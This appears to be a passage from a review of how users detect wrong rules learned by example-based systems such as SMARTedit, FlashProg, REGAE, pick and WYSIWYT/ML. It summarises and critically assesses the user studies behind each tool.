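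Watching the first few predictions can falsely reassure a user. In one test, one of the researchers taught SMARTedit to reformat an array of numbers, a task of 117 rounds. After two demonstrations, SMARTedit got rounds 3 to 18 right. Round 19 crossed the end of a row, where two candidate rules gave different results for the first time, and the wrong one had the higher probability. SMARTedit could run without interruption, starting slowly so that the user could check it and then speeding up. A user who started such a run after two demonstrations and stopped checking after ten correct rounds would have missed the error.

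Six computer science undergraduates tried SMARTedit in a pilot study. Four completed all of the first six tasks, and the other two failed only the fifth. The seventh task needed a loop inside another loop, and only one student managed it that way. Students failed because they did not pay the close attention needed to steer SMARTedit out of the inner loop. They had assumed that it would learn when to stop. Eager's highlights also could not show when a loop would stop.

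The students complained most about the lack of a multi-level undo. If a user pressed "Step" after a wrong guess, SMARTedit treated the guess as correct, which could eliminate every candidate and force the user to start again. Eager was safer in this respect, because users confirmed a prediction only by performing the action themselves.

In *Mixed Initiative Interfaces for Learning Tasks*, Wolfman, Lau and colleagues (2001) extended SMARTedit to direct users' attention to the cases that mattered. The system could jump to an example on which the candidate programs disagreed and ask for a demonstration. It could also run the program only while its confidence stayed above 99.9%. This helps with the first step of detection, since users no longer have to wait for such an example or think of one.

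The only evidence on whether it worked is informal comments from collaborators and students in the department. One user gave the original SMARTedit two examples, thought they were enough and let it run, then did not notice when it made a mistake on an irregular item. The extended version correctly recommended demonstrating that item, but the user missed the recommendation and pressed "Run". Wolfman and colleagues then made the recommendations more conspicuous, but had not yet run a formal study. Some users welcomed the guidance, while others resented the system taking control of the interaction.

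### CoScripter and Lau's lessons

CoScripter recorded what a user did on the web as a list of steps in plain English, which users could edit to change the program. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, a paper on programming by demonstration (PBD), Lau (2008) explains that the plain English was meant to let people read the instructions and trust that nothing unexpected would happen. Later tools such as FlashProg also paraphrased learned programs in English.

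Even when a script is readable, the user may not see the rule the system learned. CoScripter had no strict grammar for its steps, so it had to interpret each one on the current page. For example, if a step was to click "Search" and the page had two buttons with that label, CoScripter could choose the wrong one. The user would have read a correct instruction while CoScripter followed a different rule. The same problem could arise with AI agents that turn a screen recording into written instructions.

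Lau drew lessons from SMARTedit, CoScripter and Sheepdog, a system that learned to configure Windows computers from recordings of experts. Lau based these lessons on user studies and informal feedback, but gives no participant numbers.

The lesson most relevant to detection is that a system can fail silently. When CoScripter misread one step in the middle of a task, the remaining steps usually went wrong too, yet it reported that it had finished successfully. Few users watched closely enough to notice. A case where the right and wrong rules gave different results had occurred in front of them, but the false report gave them a reason not to look.

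SMARTedit failed differently when the user made a mistake in a demonstration or wanted something the system could not represent. No candidate rule remained, so SMARTedit stopped making predictions. The user could see that it had failed but could not tell which of the two causes was responsible, and could only start again.

Lau's point about the level of description matters whenever users try to find a wrong rule by reading it. SMARTedit users complained about instructions such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant "make the text bold", and thought that "delete all hyperlinks" would be clearer than a series of small editing commands. Users can sometimes handle technical detail, though. Turvy's users learned to talk about words before colons, but they had heard these descriptions while looking at the selected words. Broad summaries can also be ambiguous. "Delete all hyperlinks" could describe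 a program that removes only the links or one that also removes the linked words.

Distrusting a system is different from failing to detect its errors, but the two problems were connected in Sheepdog. Its intended users, system administrators, could find out what a procedure would do only by running it, and they worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau notes that 99% accuracy is not reassuring if the remaining 1% can be destructive. A few trial runs would usually miss a fault that rare.

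Lau's other lessons, such as making systems easy to correct and letting them cope with interruptions, mostly concern what happens after detection or are unrelated to it. The exception is the lesson about whether automation is worth the effort, which for Lau includes the effort of supervising the system. SMARTedit saved the students in its pilot time only after about 15 repetitions. Only long tasks were therefore worth automating, and watching every repetition of those would use up much of the time saved.

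## FlashProg: reading the program or answering questions about it

Some later tools show users where a learned rule may be wrong, so that they don't have to watch every repetition. FlashProg, a web application from Microsoft Research, does this for people who want to turn a text file into a table. The user highlights one or two items in the file, such as names in a list of contacts. FlashProg learns a program from these examples, uses a paler colour to highlight everything else the program finds, and fills in the table. If the user sees a mistake, she can highlight another example or click a wrong highlight to reject it.

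A few examples can leave up to 10³⁰ candidate programs, because the choices within a program multiply. To extract a piece of text, a program needs one rule for where the piece starts and another for where it ends. If 1,000 starting rules and 1,000 ending rules fit the examples, they combine into a million programs. A program that joins five such pieces has (10⁶)⁵ = 10³⁰ versions, although these contain only 10,000 starting and ending rules. FlashProg saves space by storing the rules instead of every combination, but no user could read a list of all the programs.

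*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) tested two tools that help FlashProg's users find the right program. The tools were a response to complaints about existing products. John Walkenbach, an Excel textbook author, had warned that Flash Fill, an Excel feature that learns from examples, could produce a lot of bad data because users would overlook the errors among mostly correct results. Users of a related Microsoft tool had complained that they could not see what it had learned. When Microsoft displayed the learned program, one expert wrote, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

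### Program Navigation and Conversational Clarification

Program Navigation shows the learned program in English, using templates written to avoid the arcane descriptions that Lau's users had disliked. Pointing at part of the description highlights the text it matches. Clicking a part lists up to five alternatives, each with the number of highlights it would add or remove.

Mayer and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, a fictional user who wants to extract the list of authors from each entry in a bibliography. The first program stops in the wrong place. Alice points at an alternative for the ending rule, sees the correct text highlighted and selects that rule. FlashProg now describes the program as "extract everything between first whitespace and first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase". This is correct, but only because FlashProg counts an ordinary surname such as "Wang" as camel case,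 which normally means joined words such as "FlashProg". A user who knew the usual meaning might well reject the program. Alice doesn't need to understand the description because she recognises the right rule from the highlighted text.

Conversational Clarification finds separating cases in the user's own file and turns them into questions, without showing the program. Suppose Alice next wants each author's name separately and highlights "J. Smith" and "L. Wang" in the first entry. Her examples fit both "one initial and a surname" and "everything between two commas". A round of clarification then works as follows.

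1. FlashProg takes its top-ranked program, here "one initial and a surname", and swaps in highly ranked alternatives for its parts to produce ten rivals.
2. It runs these programs on the rest of the bibliography and finds the first place where a rival gives a different result. One entry contains "C. D. Richards". The top-ranked program highlights "D. Richards", and the rival highlights the whole name.
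3. FlashProg asks Alice whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing.
4. Alice chooses "C. D. Richards". Her answer becomes a third example, and FlashProg learns again without the programs that contradict it.

In Mayer and colleagues' account, FlashProg has the right program once the user answers another question about whether the word "and" belongs to a name. In most of their tests, no item needed more than five rounds.

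When FlashProg asks a question, it does the first two steps of detection by finding the separating case and showing it to the user. She still has to recognise the right result, but she can choose it from a short list and does not have to work out which rule caused the error.

### Errors in the 2015 study

For their experiment, Mayer and colleagues chose three real files, supplied by customers, that contained several ambiguities. One was a list of banks in which the postal codes were easy to confuse with other numbers. Another contained Amazon search results for "chair". The third was a log of five biology experiments, and the most obvious program would miss one of them.

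The researchers worked through the files beforehand and picked values that needed attention: 6 in the bank list, 13 in the search results and 12 in the log. They counted errors only at these checkpoints. Otherwise, a single missed experiment in the log would have counted as more than 140 errors.

Twenty-nine people completed the study. Each worked on all three files, once with highlighting alone, once with Program Navigation and once with Conversational Clarification. Three groups used these versions in different orders. Participants had a sample of the table they were supposed to produce, but nobody told them about their errors.

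| Measure | Conversational Clarification | Program Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, compared with highlighting alone | Fewer (p = 0.01) | Fewer (p = 0.06) |
| Completion time, compared with highlighting alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Participants who used the tool | 27 of 29 (93%) | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Average usefulness rating, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Confidence in the finished table | Higher (p = 0.07) | No significant difference |
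| Trust in the program on other files | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. Mayer and colleagues describe both reductions in errors as significant, but the p-value for Program Navigation, 0.06, is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also compared the two tools with each other, making three comparisons. A simple correction for this multiplies each p-value by three, giving 0.03 for the questions and 0.18 for Program Navigation. So the evidence that answering questions reduces errors is reasonably good, but the evidence that reading the program does is weak.

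The two tools did not differ significantly in errors, so the study does not establish that questions work better than reading. The later paper *Interactive Program Synthesis* says the questions "vastly outperformed" the alternatives in speed and confidence. This overstates the result, because the study found no significant difference in time and only a weak one in confidence.

It is also unclear why Program Navigation would have helped. More than half of the participants did not use it, and nine of the 13 who did use it did not report opening the alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people may have caught more errors because they looked at the screen for longer, but the completion times don't support this.

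Only one of the 29 participants had no programming experience, and 20 had programmed for at least five years. More experienced programmers did not make significantly fewer errors, but with a single non-programmer in the sample, this is weak evidence of how end users would do. If most people with programming experience ignored an English description of a program, end users would probably ignore it too.

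At least 50 more people started the study but gave up, so fewer than four in ten finished. The researchers counted errors in any tasks these people completed before quitting, but only those who finished answered the survey. People who found FlashProg confusing were presumably more likely to leave, and end users may be overrepresented among those who left. Some people who finished also had trouble with the questions. One of them, a 19-year-old novice programmer, did not understand the answer boxes until she noticed that pointing at one highlighted the corresponding text in the file.

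### Confidence, speed and usefulness

Participants who were more confident in a table tended to have fewer errors in it, but the correlation was weak (−0.25, p = 0.07). Their confidence was poorly calibrated, so a user who relied on it would still miss many errors.

Neither tool made participants more willing to trust the program on other files, which matters because the researchers had chosen tasks in which people would want to reuse it. The participants' caution was reasonable, because FlashProg takes its questions from the current file and so cannot ask about formats that appear only in later files. If every author in Alice's bibliography had only one initial, she would never see a question about "C. D. Richards". A tool that invents test strings can ask about formats that the file doesn't contain.

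Usefulness ratings are a poor substitute for counting errors, since people do not always prefer the tool they perform better with. In *Programming by Example*, Santolucito, Goldman and colleagues (2018) asked 27 IT professionals to write scripts for three tasks: extracting file names, moving image files and printing PDFs. Each person did the tasks in both PowerShell, an ordinary scripting language, and StriSynth, a tool that learns scripts from examples. The researchers presented both as versions of StriSynth so that participants would not favour the familiar name or try to please the developers.

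Participants were faster with StriSynth, significantly so for moving files and printing, but they rated PowerShell as more helpful for all three tasks. Santolucito and colleagues did not ask participants what they meant by "helpful", so the reason is unknown. Participants may have wrongly believed that PowerShell was faster, or they may have valued something other than speed, such as familiar programming concepts. Mayer (2017), *Interactive Programming by Example*, describes an earlier StriSynth study in which many users preferred StriSynth but would have liked both kinds of tool.

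StriSynth sped up the ten participants who had never used PowerShell proportionally more than it did the other 17. This is encouraging for people who cannot read code, but the study did not measure whether anyone noticed a wrong rule. A person can also finish quickly by accepting a script after too few checks.

### Developers who could read the code

In *Programming Not Only by Example*, Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) tested what people can do with a learned program when they can read it. Their tool shows the code and the value it produces after each step. Besides giving more examples, the user can mark parts of the code to keep or remove.

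In one illustration, the task is to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a text. The first example is a long string in which "bd" is the most frequent pair and also comes at the end. The tool proposes a program that returns the last two letters. To correct it with examples alone, the user has to invent a string that ends in some other pair, but the new controls let her reject the step "take the last two letters" directly.

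Examples cannot remove every unwanted step. For instance, a program that reverses a list twice gives the same results as it would without those steps. The program is clumsy, but it does not follow a wrong rule.

The researchers divided 32 developers and computer science students into three groups and gave them three programming tasks. Only eight already knew Scala, the language of the generated programs. The last two columns of the table below add up the sessions from all three tasks.

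| Feedback allowed | Median time per round, by task | Sessions that ended with an accepted program | Accepted programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 71 to 168 seconds | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Keeping or removing parts only | 50 to 61 seconds | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| Both | 54 to 96 seconds | 29 | 24 (83%) |

Marking parts of the code was quicker than thinking of an example, but it took more rounds, and the total time did not differ significantly. In all, participants accepted a wrong program in 15 of 85 sessions, although they could see the code and its intermediate results. The numbers are too small to rank the three methods with confidence.

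Peleg and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the lower accuracy in the group that could only mark parts. This group saw the program's intermediate values only for the original example, whereas the others could see them for every example they had added. A new example therefore eliminates candidate programs and also gives the user another case on which to check the program, while removing a suspicious step only eliminates candidates.

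Peleg and colleagues designed the method for people who are comfortable with code, and an end user can't be expected to know which steps to reject. The intermediate values might help her more. She may not understand a command that takes the last two characters, but she can see a long string become "bd" in one step and wonder how the program could have counted anything. Nine participants, including some who were new to Scala, said without being asked that these values had helped them. It is still unknown whether the values would help people who have never programmed.

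### When the right answer is missing

Conversational Clarification compares only a few highly ranked programs, so the right one may not be among them. Suppose the entry in Alice's bibliography reads "C. D. Richards Jr." and she wants the full name, but both programs leave out "Jr.". If she picks "C. D. Richards" as the closest answer, she gives FlashProg a wrong example. If she picks "nothing", FlashProg marks both suggestions as wrong, and she can highlight the correct text herself.

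The mistake is harder to notice when all the programs FlashProg compares leave out "Jr." in the same way. FlashProg then asks no question, and Alice may take this as a sign that the program is right.

Asking more questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because it is hard to know when to stop. Mayer describes a later prototype that learned how to print lists. It asked whether a list should appear as "[1, 23]" or "[1, 2, 3]". After Mayer chose the second, it asked whether a longer list should appear as "[1, 2, 34]" or "[1, 2, 3, 4]", and it could have continued forever. A person would consider the first answer enough, but the prototype could still construct programs that went wrong only on longer lists. Mayer had found no general rule for when to stop.

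*Interactive Program Synthesis* describes a practical compromise for Flash Fill. The system samples 2,000 candidate programs, scores possible questions by how much they would help, and stops asking when the best score falls below a threshold. In tests on 457 tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly, it stopped with a wrong program only twice. It asked unnecessary questions in 113 tasks, but never more than four. These results are impressive but probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set the threshold using scores from the same tasks, and real users make mistakes.

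### Questions for people who cannot program

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, tested a similar method on people much closer to end users. They recruited 11 university students who were not studying computer science and had no experience with SQL, a database query language. The students were given written requests, such as "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets", and did not demonstrate anything themselves. A language model had already generated several candidate queries for each request.

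One candidate for this request lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returns the names that appear in both lists. The mistake is hard to spot in the code, even for an expert. But suppose a small database contains an Alice Jones with a dog and an Alice Smith with a cat. The query returns "Alice", although neither of them has both pets, and a person who knows no SQL can see that this is wrong.

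The system, called APEL, searched for small databases, averaging about eight records, on which the candidate queries gave different results. The students chose the result they thought matched the request and were right 72% of the time. By combining their answers, APEL selected the right query for 75% of 240 requests, compared with 59% for the language model's first choice. The database experts who originally wrote queries for these requests were also right 75% of the time.

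APEL could do this with unreliable answers because it never treated one as final. Suppose query A starts with a probability of 60% and query B with 40%, and a student chooses B's result. If students choose correctly 72% of the time and there are only two options, the probability of B becomes

0.4 × 0.72 / (0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.28) ≈ 63%.

A second student who agrees would raise it to about 82%. FlashProg, by contrast, turns every answer into an example that the program must fit, so one wrong answer can eliminate the intended rule. If a user had an independent 72% chance of answering each question correctly, they would answer both of two questions correctly only 52% of the time.

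Missing answers were a problem here too. None of the candidate queries was correct for 12% of the requests, and for 31% in the hardest group. Students could choose "none of the above", but that could not give them the correct query.

An end user working alone would have no one else's answers to combine with her own. But she would know what she wanted, whereas the students had to interpret requests written by somebody else. Some requests were ambiguous. For example, one asked for the number of Kyle's friends, but the database contained two students named Kyle. Zhong and colleagues also paid the students, with a bonus for accuracy, and some still found the work so boring that they would not want to do it again.

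## REGAE and pick: checking a rule against generated cases

Two tools, REGAE and pick, generate their own test cases, while FlashProg takes its questions from the user's own file. REGAE and pick both produce regular expressions. A regular expression is a compact description of a set of strings, which a program uses to check whether a piece of text matches. For example, `\+?[0-9]+` matches an optional plus sign followed by one or more digits, such as 4412 or +4412.

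### How REGAE makes test strings

*Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples* (Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues, 2020) describes REGAE, which learns a pattern from strings that the user wants it to accept or reject. Examples alone are often not enough. Of 122 tasks the researchers collected from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, only 18 could be solved from the examples in the original post.

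A fictional user, Alex, wants the phone-number pattern above. After a few examples, REGAE proposes patterns that require a 7, 8 or 9, or at least five characters. Alex adds the number 123, but the new patterns are wrong too. He then marks the plus sign in +91789 as literal and the digits after it as general. The literal mark makes REGAE favour patterns that contain a plus sign. The general mark makes it favour "any digit" and stops it from using the particular digits in the example. The marks steer REGAE away from the wrong patterns, so Alex doesn't have to think of another counterexample.

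The right pattern is now at the top of the list, but Alex is not sure of it. He asks for strings similar to his examples, and REGAE generates them by changing one character of an example at a time. For each position, it looks for one replacement that the pattern accepts and one that the pattern rejects.

| Character changed in +91789 | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The plus sign | 391789 | a91789 |
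| The first 9 | +41789 | +x1789 |
| The 1 | +96789 | +9-789 |

These changes never alter the length, so they cannot turn +91789 into an empty string or a lone plus sign. To reach such corner cases, REGAE converts the pattern into a diagram of states, which record how much of the pattern a string has matched so far. It then follows every branch of the diagram at least once, picking a random character that fits each branch. For the phone-number pattern, the branches give strings like these:

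| Matched so far | What comes next | Test string | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The string ends | (empty) | Rejected |
| Nothing | A plus sign | + | Rejected |
| Nothing | A digit | 7 | Accepted |
| Nothing | Anything else | a | Rejected |
| A plus sign only | A digit | +7 | Accepted |
| A plus sign only | Anything else | ++ | Rejected |
| At least one digit | Another digit | 74 | Accepted |
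| At least one digit | Anything else | 7+ | Rejected |

The lone plus sign is easy to overlook. In Zhang and colleagues' diagram of this pattern, a plus sign leads to the same accepting state as a digit, so the diagram would accept "+" as a phone number, although the text correctly describes the pattern as rejecting it.

Alex can also select two patterns and ask for strings that only one of them accepts. For example, a pattern that allows any number of plus signs accepts ++7, but one that allows at most one plus sign does not.

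REGAE follows the branches of the learned rule, which may lack a distinction that the user cares about. Suppose Alex wants to allow at most 15 digits. The learned pattern has a single loop for digits, and REGAE can stop after one pass through it. The similar strings are only as long as his examples. Alex might see no wrong result because neither set includes a number with 16 digits.

### What the REGAE study measured

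Zhang and colleagues recruited 12 computer science students, all with at least two years of programming experience. Each student had 15 minutes for each of two tasks, one with the full version of REGAE and one with a reduced version. With the reduced version, students had to invent their own counterexamples or mark parts of the learned pattern to keep or remove, as Peleg and colleagues' developers had done.

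| Measure | Full version | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Students who found a correct pattern | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Average number of rounds | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Average time, counting a timeout as 15 minutes | 7.3 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Confidence in the pattern, out of 7 | 7 | 3.5 |

Eight students succeeded only with the full version, and none succeeded only with the reduced one. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time (2 × ½⁸), so the evidence of a benefit is convincing despite the small sample.

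The cause of the benefit is less clear, because the full version added two features at once. Marking characters helps REGAE find the right rule, and the generated strings help the user notice a wrong one. All 12 students used both features and praised the marking. Seven liked the generated strings without reservation, while four liked them but found it hard to tell which ones to look at.

Seven students reused some of the strings as counterexamples, which means they had recognised wrong results in cases they had not invented. This is the best evidence that the strings helped with detection. One student who was good at regular expressions wrote that "many times there are corner cases I simply don't see beforehand".

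Zhang and colleagues argue that working with examples suits non-programmers better than reading code, but all their participants were programmers. An end user of REGAE would still have to look through a list of patterns, choose one and know to ask for test strings. Everyone who used the full version was right, so the high confidence was justified, but this also means the study cannot show whether generated strings would make people less confident in a wrong pattern.

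### How pick narrows down AI-generated candidates

A user of pick describes the pattern in words, and a language model writes several candidates. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) show in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* why a single answer from a model can be risky. In September 2025, they asked GPT-5 for a pattern that checks dates in day-month-year order. Its pattern put the month first, so it would reject 31-01-2026. When they asked it to exclude impossible dates as well, it wrote a much longer pattern that accepts "05" as a complete date. Few people would find that mistake by reading the pattern, but anyone shown "05" could see that it is not a date. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

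The tool shows the user two strings at a time, chosen where possible so that the candidates disagree about them. The user accepts or rejects each string, or marks it as unsure. Each decision counts for or against all the candidates:

- If the user accepts a string, every candidate that accepts it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote.
- If the user rejects a string, every candidate that accepts it gets a downvote. The others get nothing, so a candidate cannot win merely because the user rejected its rivals.
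- Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. To win, a candidate must also have at least one upvote, or more if the user changes the setting.

Prasad and colleagues illustrate this with four candidate patterns for Unix file paths, here called A to D.

| String | User's decision | Downvotes for A, B, C, D | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | Accept | 0, 1, 1, 0 | None |
| ../a/ | Accept | 1, 1, 2, 0 | C |
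| /a | Accept | 1, 2, 3, 0 | B |
| // | Reject | 2, 2, 3, 0 | A |

Candidate D wins, and the user has not had to read any of the patterns.

In the study of regular expressions, 150 people recruited online, split into three groups of 50, worked on four tasks. One group chose from a list of four patterns and could answer that none was right. The other two groups used pick to classify strings, one with the list visible and the other with it hidden. For the date task, none of the four patterns was right, and the participants were not told this.

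| Task | Correct when choosing from the list | Correct with pick, list visible | Correct with pick, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b, with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no right candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Both pick groups did significantly better on the words and the dates, but only the pick group that couldn't see the list did significantly better on the times. The most popular wrong pattern for the words accepted only strings of even length, a mistake that the string "aba" exposes. Thirteen people in the list group used regular expressions regularly, yet none of them got both the words and the dates right. Seeing the list made no significant difference to pick's users, so there is no evidence that reading the patterns added to the help they got from judging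 the strings.

In another study, 150 new participants worked on rules about who may view or edit documents and systems. Accuracy was 14 to 30 percentage points higher with pick, and on two of the three tasks at least one pick group did significantly better.

Another 50 people used pick to choose formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. They did not need to know the notation, and they got 56% of answers right. People trained in the notation got 43% and 44% right in two earlier studies, but they wrote the formulas themselves. Pick's users did clearly better on only one of the three problems, and on another they scored somewhat lower, though not significantly.

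These participants were not end users either. All of them had programming experience, and those in the regular-expression study had at least seen regular expressions before. They also had the intended rule in writing, whereas an end user with an unusual requirement may never have put it into words. The study materials, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages (Artifact)*, told them to follow the stated specification rather than an intuitive reading of it.

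### When no candidate is right

The four date patterns had different faults:

- One required a two-digit year.
- One gave no month more than 30 days.
- One gave the long months 30 days and the short ones, apart from February, 31.
- One accepted any digits in the right places.

In the group that chose from the list, 19 of 50 people picked the pattern that mixed up the long and short months. Only 13 concluded that none of the listed patterns was right.

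With pick, a participant could reach the same conclusion by judging a few dates. Suppose she accepts 01/31/2026 and 03/31/2026. Every pattern except "any digits" rejects both dates, so pick eliminates the others. In the studies, a pattern needed four upvotes to win, and "any digits" has only two, so pick has to keep testing it. The four digits for month and day have 10,000 combinations, but only 366 are real dates. A random string that this pattern accepts is almost certainly not a real date, like 73/86/2041. After she rejects two such strings, no candidate is left.

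If pick had been set to require only one upvote, it would have stopped as soon as "any digits" was the only pattern left, and she would have ended up with a wrong rule. A tool can detect that every candidate is wrong only if it keeps testing when one is left.

A tool that only chooses among candidates cannot do this, because it measures how well they fit compared with each other. Suppose two wrong rules start out equally likely. The user's answers would have a probability of 2% if the first rule were right and 0.1% if the second were. The probability of the first rule then becomes

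0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001) ≈ 95%.

Both rules fit the answers badly, but their probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the one that fits less badly looks nearly certain. Asking more questions can push its probability even higher. APEL, which combined students' answers about database queries, has this weakness when none of its candidate queries is right. In pick, the downvotes do not have to add up to a fixed total, so every candidate can fail.

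Like FlashProg, pick can miss a fault that all the candidates share. If every date pattern rejected 29 February and one was otherwise correct, comparing the patterns would never produce that date. The last remaining pattern would probably pass the rest of its tests, because a random string is unlikely to be 29 February.

An empty result can also be a false alarm. Each time a user misjudges a string, the right rule gets a downvote, and two downvotes eliminate it. If she has a 10% chance of misjudging each string, independently of the others, the chance of at least two mistakes in eight strings is about 19%.

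In the study of access rules, one of the candidates was always right, but people using pick were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate as people choosing from a list. Prasad and colleagues did not test whether this difference was significant. The difference suggests that some of the success on the date task came from a general tendency to reject every candidate.

A false alarm is still easier to handle than a wrong rule that looks right, because the user knows something needs attention. She can review her decisions, and if she corrects a mistake, an eliminated candidate returns. She can also reword the description, and pick then applies her earlier decisions to the new candidates. The studies did not test whether people who reworded a description then found the right rule.

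### Showing the search itself

When no candidate is right, a user might also want to know which rules the tool has already tried. *Interpretable Program Synthesis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended REGAE to show this in three ways. A line chart, updated during the search, shows how many patterns REGAE has tried and how many of the user's examples each one satisfies. A sample view lists some of these patterns, including those that came closest. A search tree groups the patterns by how REGAE built them, and the user can tell REGAE to try a branch next or never to try it again.

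In the researchers' example, REGAE tries more than 6,000 patterns for comma-separated numbers in 20 seconds without finding the right one. The tree shows that it has spent most of that time on "either this or that" and "not this" patterns. The user blocks both branches and favours patterns that put one part after another, which eventually leads REGAE to the right pattern.

Eighteen students who had used regular expressions each did one task with the extended version and another with ordinary REGAE, with 20 minutes per task. Eleven succeeded with the extended version and five with the ordinary one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). On the two hardest tasks, students succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts with the extended version and in none with the ordinary one (p = 0.04). The researchers turned to these two tasks to explain the overall result, so this is weaker evidence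 than a planned comparison. Ordinary REGAE's perfect score in 2020 came from easier tasks, and these failures show that users don't always succeed with it on harder ones.

The study mainly concerned searches that found nothing, which users notice anyway, so it provides less evidence about whether they can detect a wrong rule that fits all the examples. But eight of the 18 students started with a wrong idea of the solution, and some of them realised this when they saw patterns based on it fail on their own examples. Thirteen students preferred the search tree, five preferred the samples, and none preferred the line chart, which showed that the search was making progress but gave them nothing to act on.

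End users would probably find the samples and the tree difficult, because both consist of code. Zhang and colleagues suggest translating the branches into ordinary language, but did not test this. The approach also requires a tool that builds and checks candidates one at a time. A language model like the one behind pick does not normally produce a record of such a search for users to inspect.

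## Text classifiers and music recommenders corrected by their users

The user of an email filter or a music recommender usually can't read its learned rule as a short program, because the rule is a statistical model, a set of numbers that the system adjusts whenever the user labels a message or rates a song. Such a model can still follow a wrong rule. Suppose an engineer moves a message about hockey from her colleague Bob into her "sports" folder. She moves it because it is about hockey, but the email program may learn to put messages from Bob there. Bob's next message about their joint project is then a separating case, because the program would file it under "sports" and she would not.

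Only the engineer can say where that message belongs. If the classifier puts it in the wrong folder, she can't conclude much from that one error, because even a good classifier may get 10 to 20% of messages wrong. A wrong rule is therefore much harder to detect in a statistical model than in a text pattern, where a single wrong result proves that the rule is wrong.

### Choosing which predictions to check

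Margaret Burnett, Todd Kulesza and their colleagues at Oregon State University studied how to help people in the engineer's position. Their 2011 paper, *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, presented a tool called WYSIWYT/ML ("What You See Is What You Test for Machine Learning"). It lists messages with the topic the classifier has given each one and highlights those most worth checking. The researchers built three versions of the tool.

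| Version | Messages it puts first | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Those whose most likely topic has the lowest probability | A pie chart of the topic probabilities |
| Distance | Those whose words differ most from the training messages | A fishbowl that is fuller for more unusual messages |
| Relevance | Those with the fewest of the 20 words that best distinguish the topics | The number of these words |

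For example, the confidence version puts a message with a 40% probability for its top topic ahead of one with 95%. The distance version turns each message into a list of word counts and computes

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

This is 0 if two messages use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. The tool averages it over all the training messages.

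Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, first tested the three methods without users, on newsgroup posts, news stories and emails that already had correct labels. All three methods found significantly more errors than random checks did. One news classifier mislabeled only 3.5% of stories overall, but 63% of those the confidence method selected. Checking 20 of its stories at random would find 0.7 errors on average, while checking 20 chosen for low confidence would find about 13.

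The researchers also simulated how people might choose messages to check without help, such as picking a typical message for each topic or messages full of words that strongly indicate a topic. Checking these messages was usually no better than checking random ones, and sometimes significantly worse, because even a poor classifier gets them right. A teacher who tests a sorted-list program only on tidy lists has the same problem.

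Forty-eight end users, none of whom had taken computer science beyond an introductory course, then used the tool. They spent ten minutes with each version, including a plain one that recommended nothing. Each time, they looked for errors among 200 messages about cars, motorcycles, computers or religion, 30 of which the classifier had misclassified.

| Version | Errors found, out of 30 | Helpfulness, out of 7 | Perceived success, out of 21 |
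|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 12.2 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| Distance | 10.3 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Relevance | 10.0 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| No recommendations | 6.5 | 2.9 | 11.4 |

All three versions did significantly better than the plain one on every measure, which is good evidence that a tool can help real end users find errors. But people found only 41% of the errors with the best version, against 22% without recommendations. The participants had not trained the classifier themselves. The "correct" topic was the newsgroup where somebody had posted the message in 1994, so participants may sometimes have had good reason to disagree with it.

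To save the user work, the tool copies each verdict to similar messages with the same predicted topic. A bar shows how many messages have a verdict. On average, participants covered 117 of the 200 messages with about 55 actions, and two participants covered all 200.

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that users could safely skip the copied approvals, because 92% of them were right. But with about 55 copied approvals per session, the system marked roughly four errors as correct without a user having approved them. Copied rejections were right only 19% of the time. The classifier got about 15% of all messages wrong, so a message with a copied rejection was hardly more likely to be misclassified than one picked at random.

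Several people can also share the checking. Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues (2011) found in *Mini-crowdsourcing end-user assessment of intelligent assistants* that a small group did more than lighten the workload, though each additional person helped less. This could suit a classifier that a whole team uses, but the engineer's colleagues don't know how she wants her own email filed.

### Errors that a classifier makes with confidence

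Checking the least confident predictions can miss errors caused by a wrong rule. If the email program has learned to associate Bob with sports, it may give his project message a 97% probability of belonging in the sports folder. The confidence version would then put the message near the bottom of the list, and the engineer would not reach it if she stopped after 55 of the 200 messages.

Groce and colleagues call confident errors "surprise failures" and expected the confidence method to miss them "almost by definition". In their simulations, the method lost all its effectiveness on these errors. The other two methods, which look for unusual messages rather than ambiguous ones, sometimes did better. The distance method found significantly more confident errors than random checks in three of six combinations of classifier and data, at every confidence threshold between 50% and 90%. The relevance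 method did so in two combinations, but only at some thresholds.

One hard-to-find error in the user study, for example, involved a short message asking whether anyone knew anything about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship. It came from the religion newsgroup, but the classifier confidently assigned it to computers. The relevance version gave it top priority because it contained none of the most informative words.

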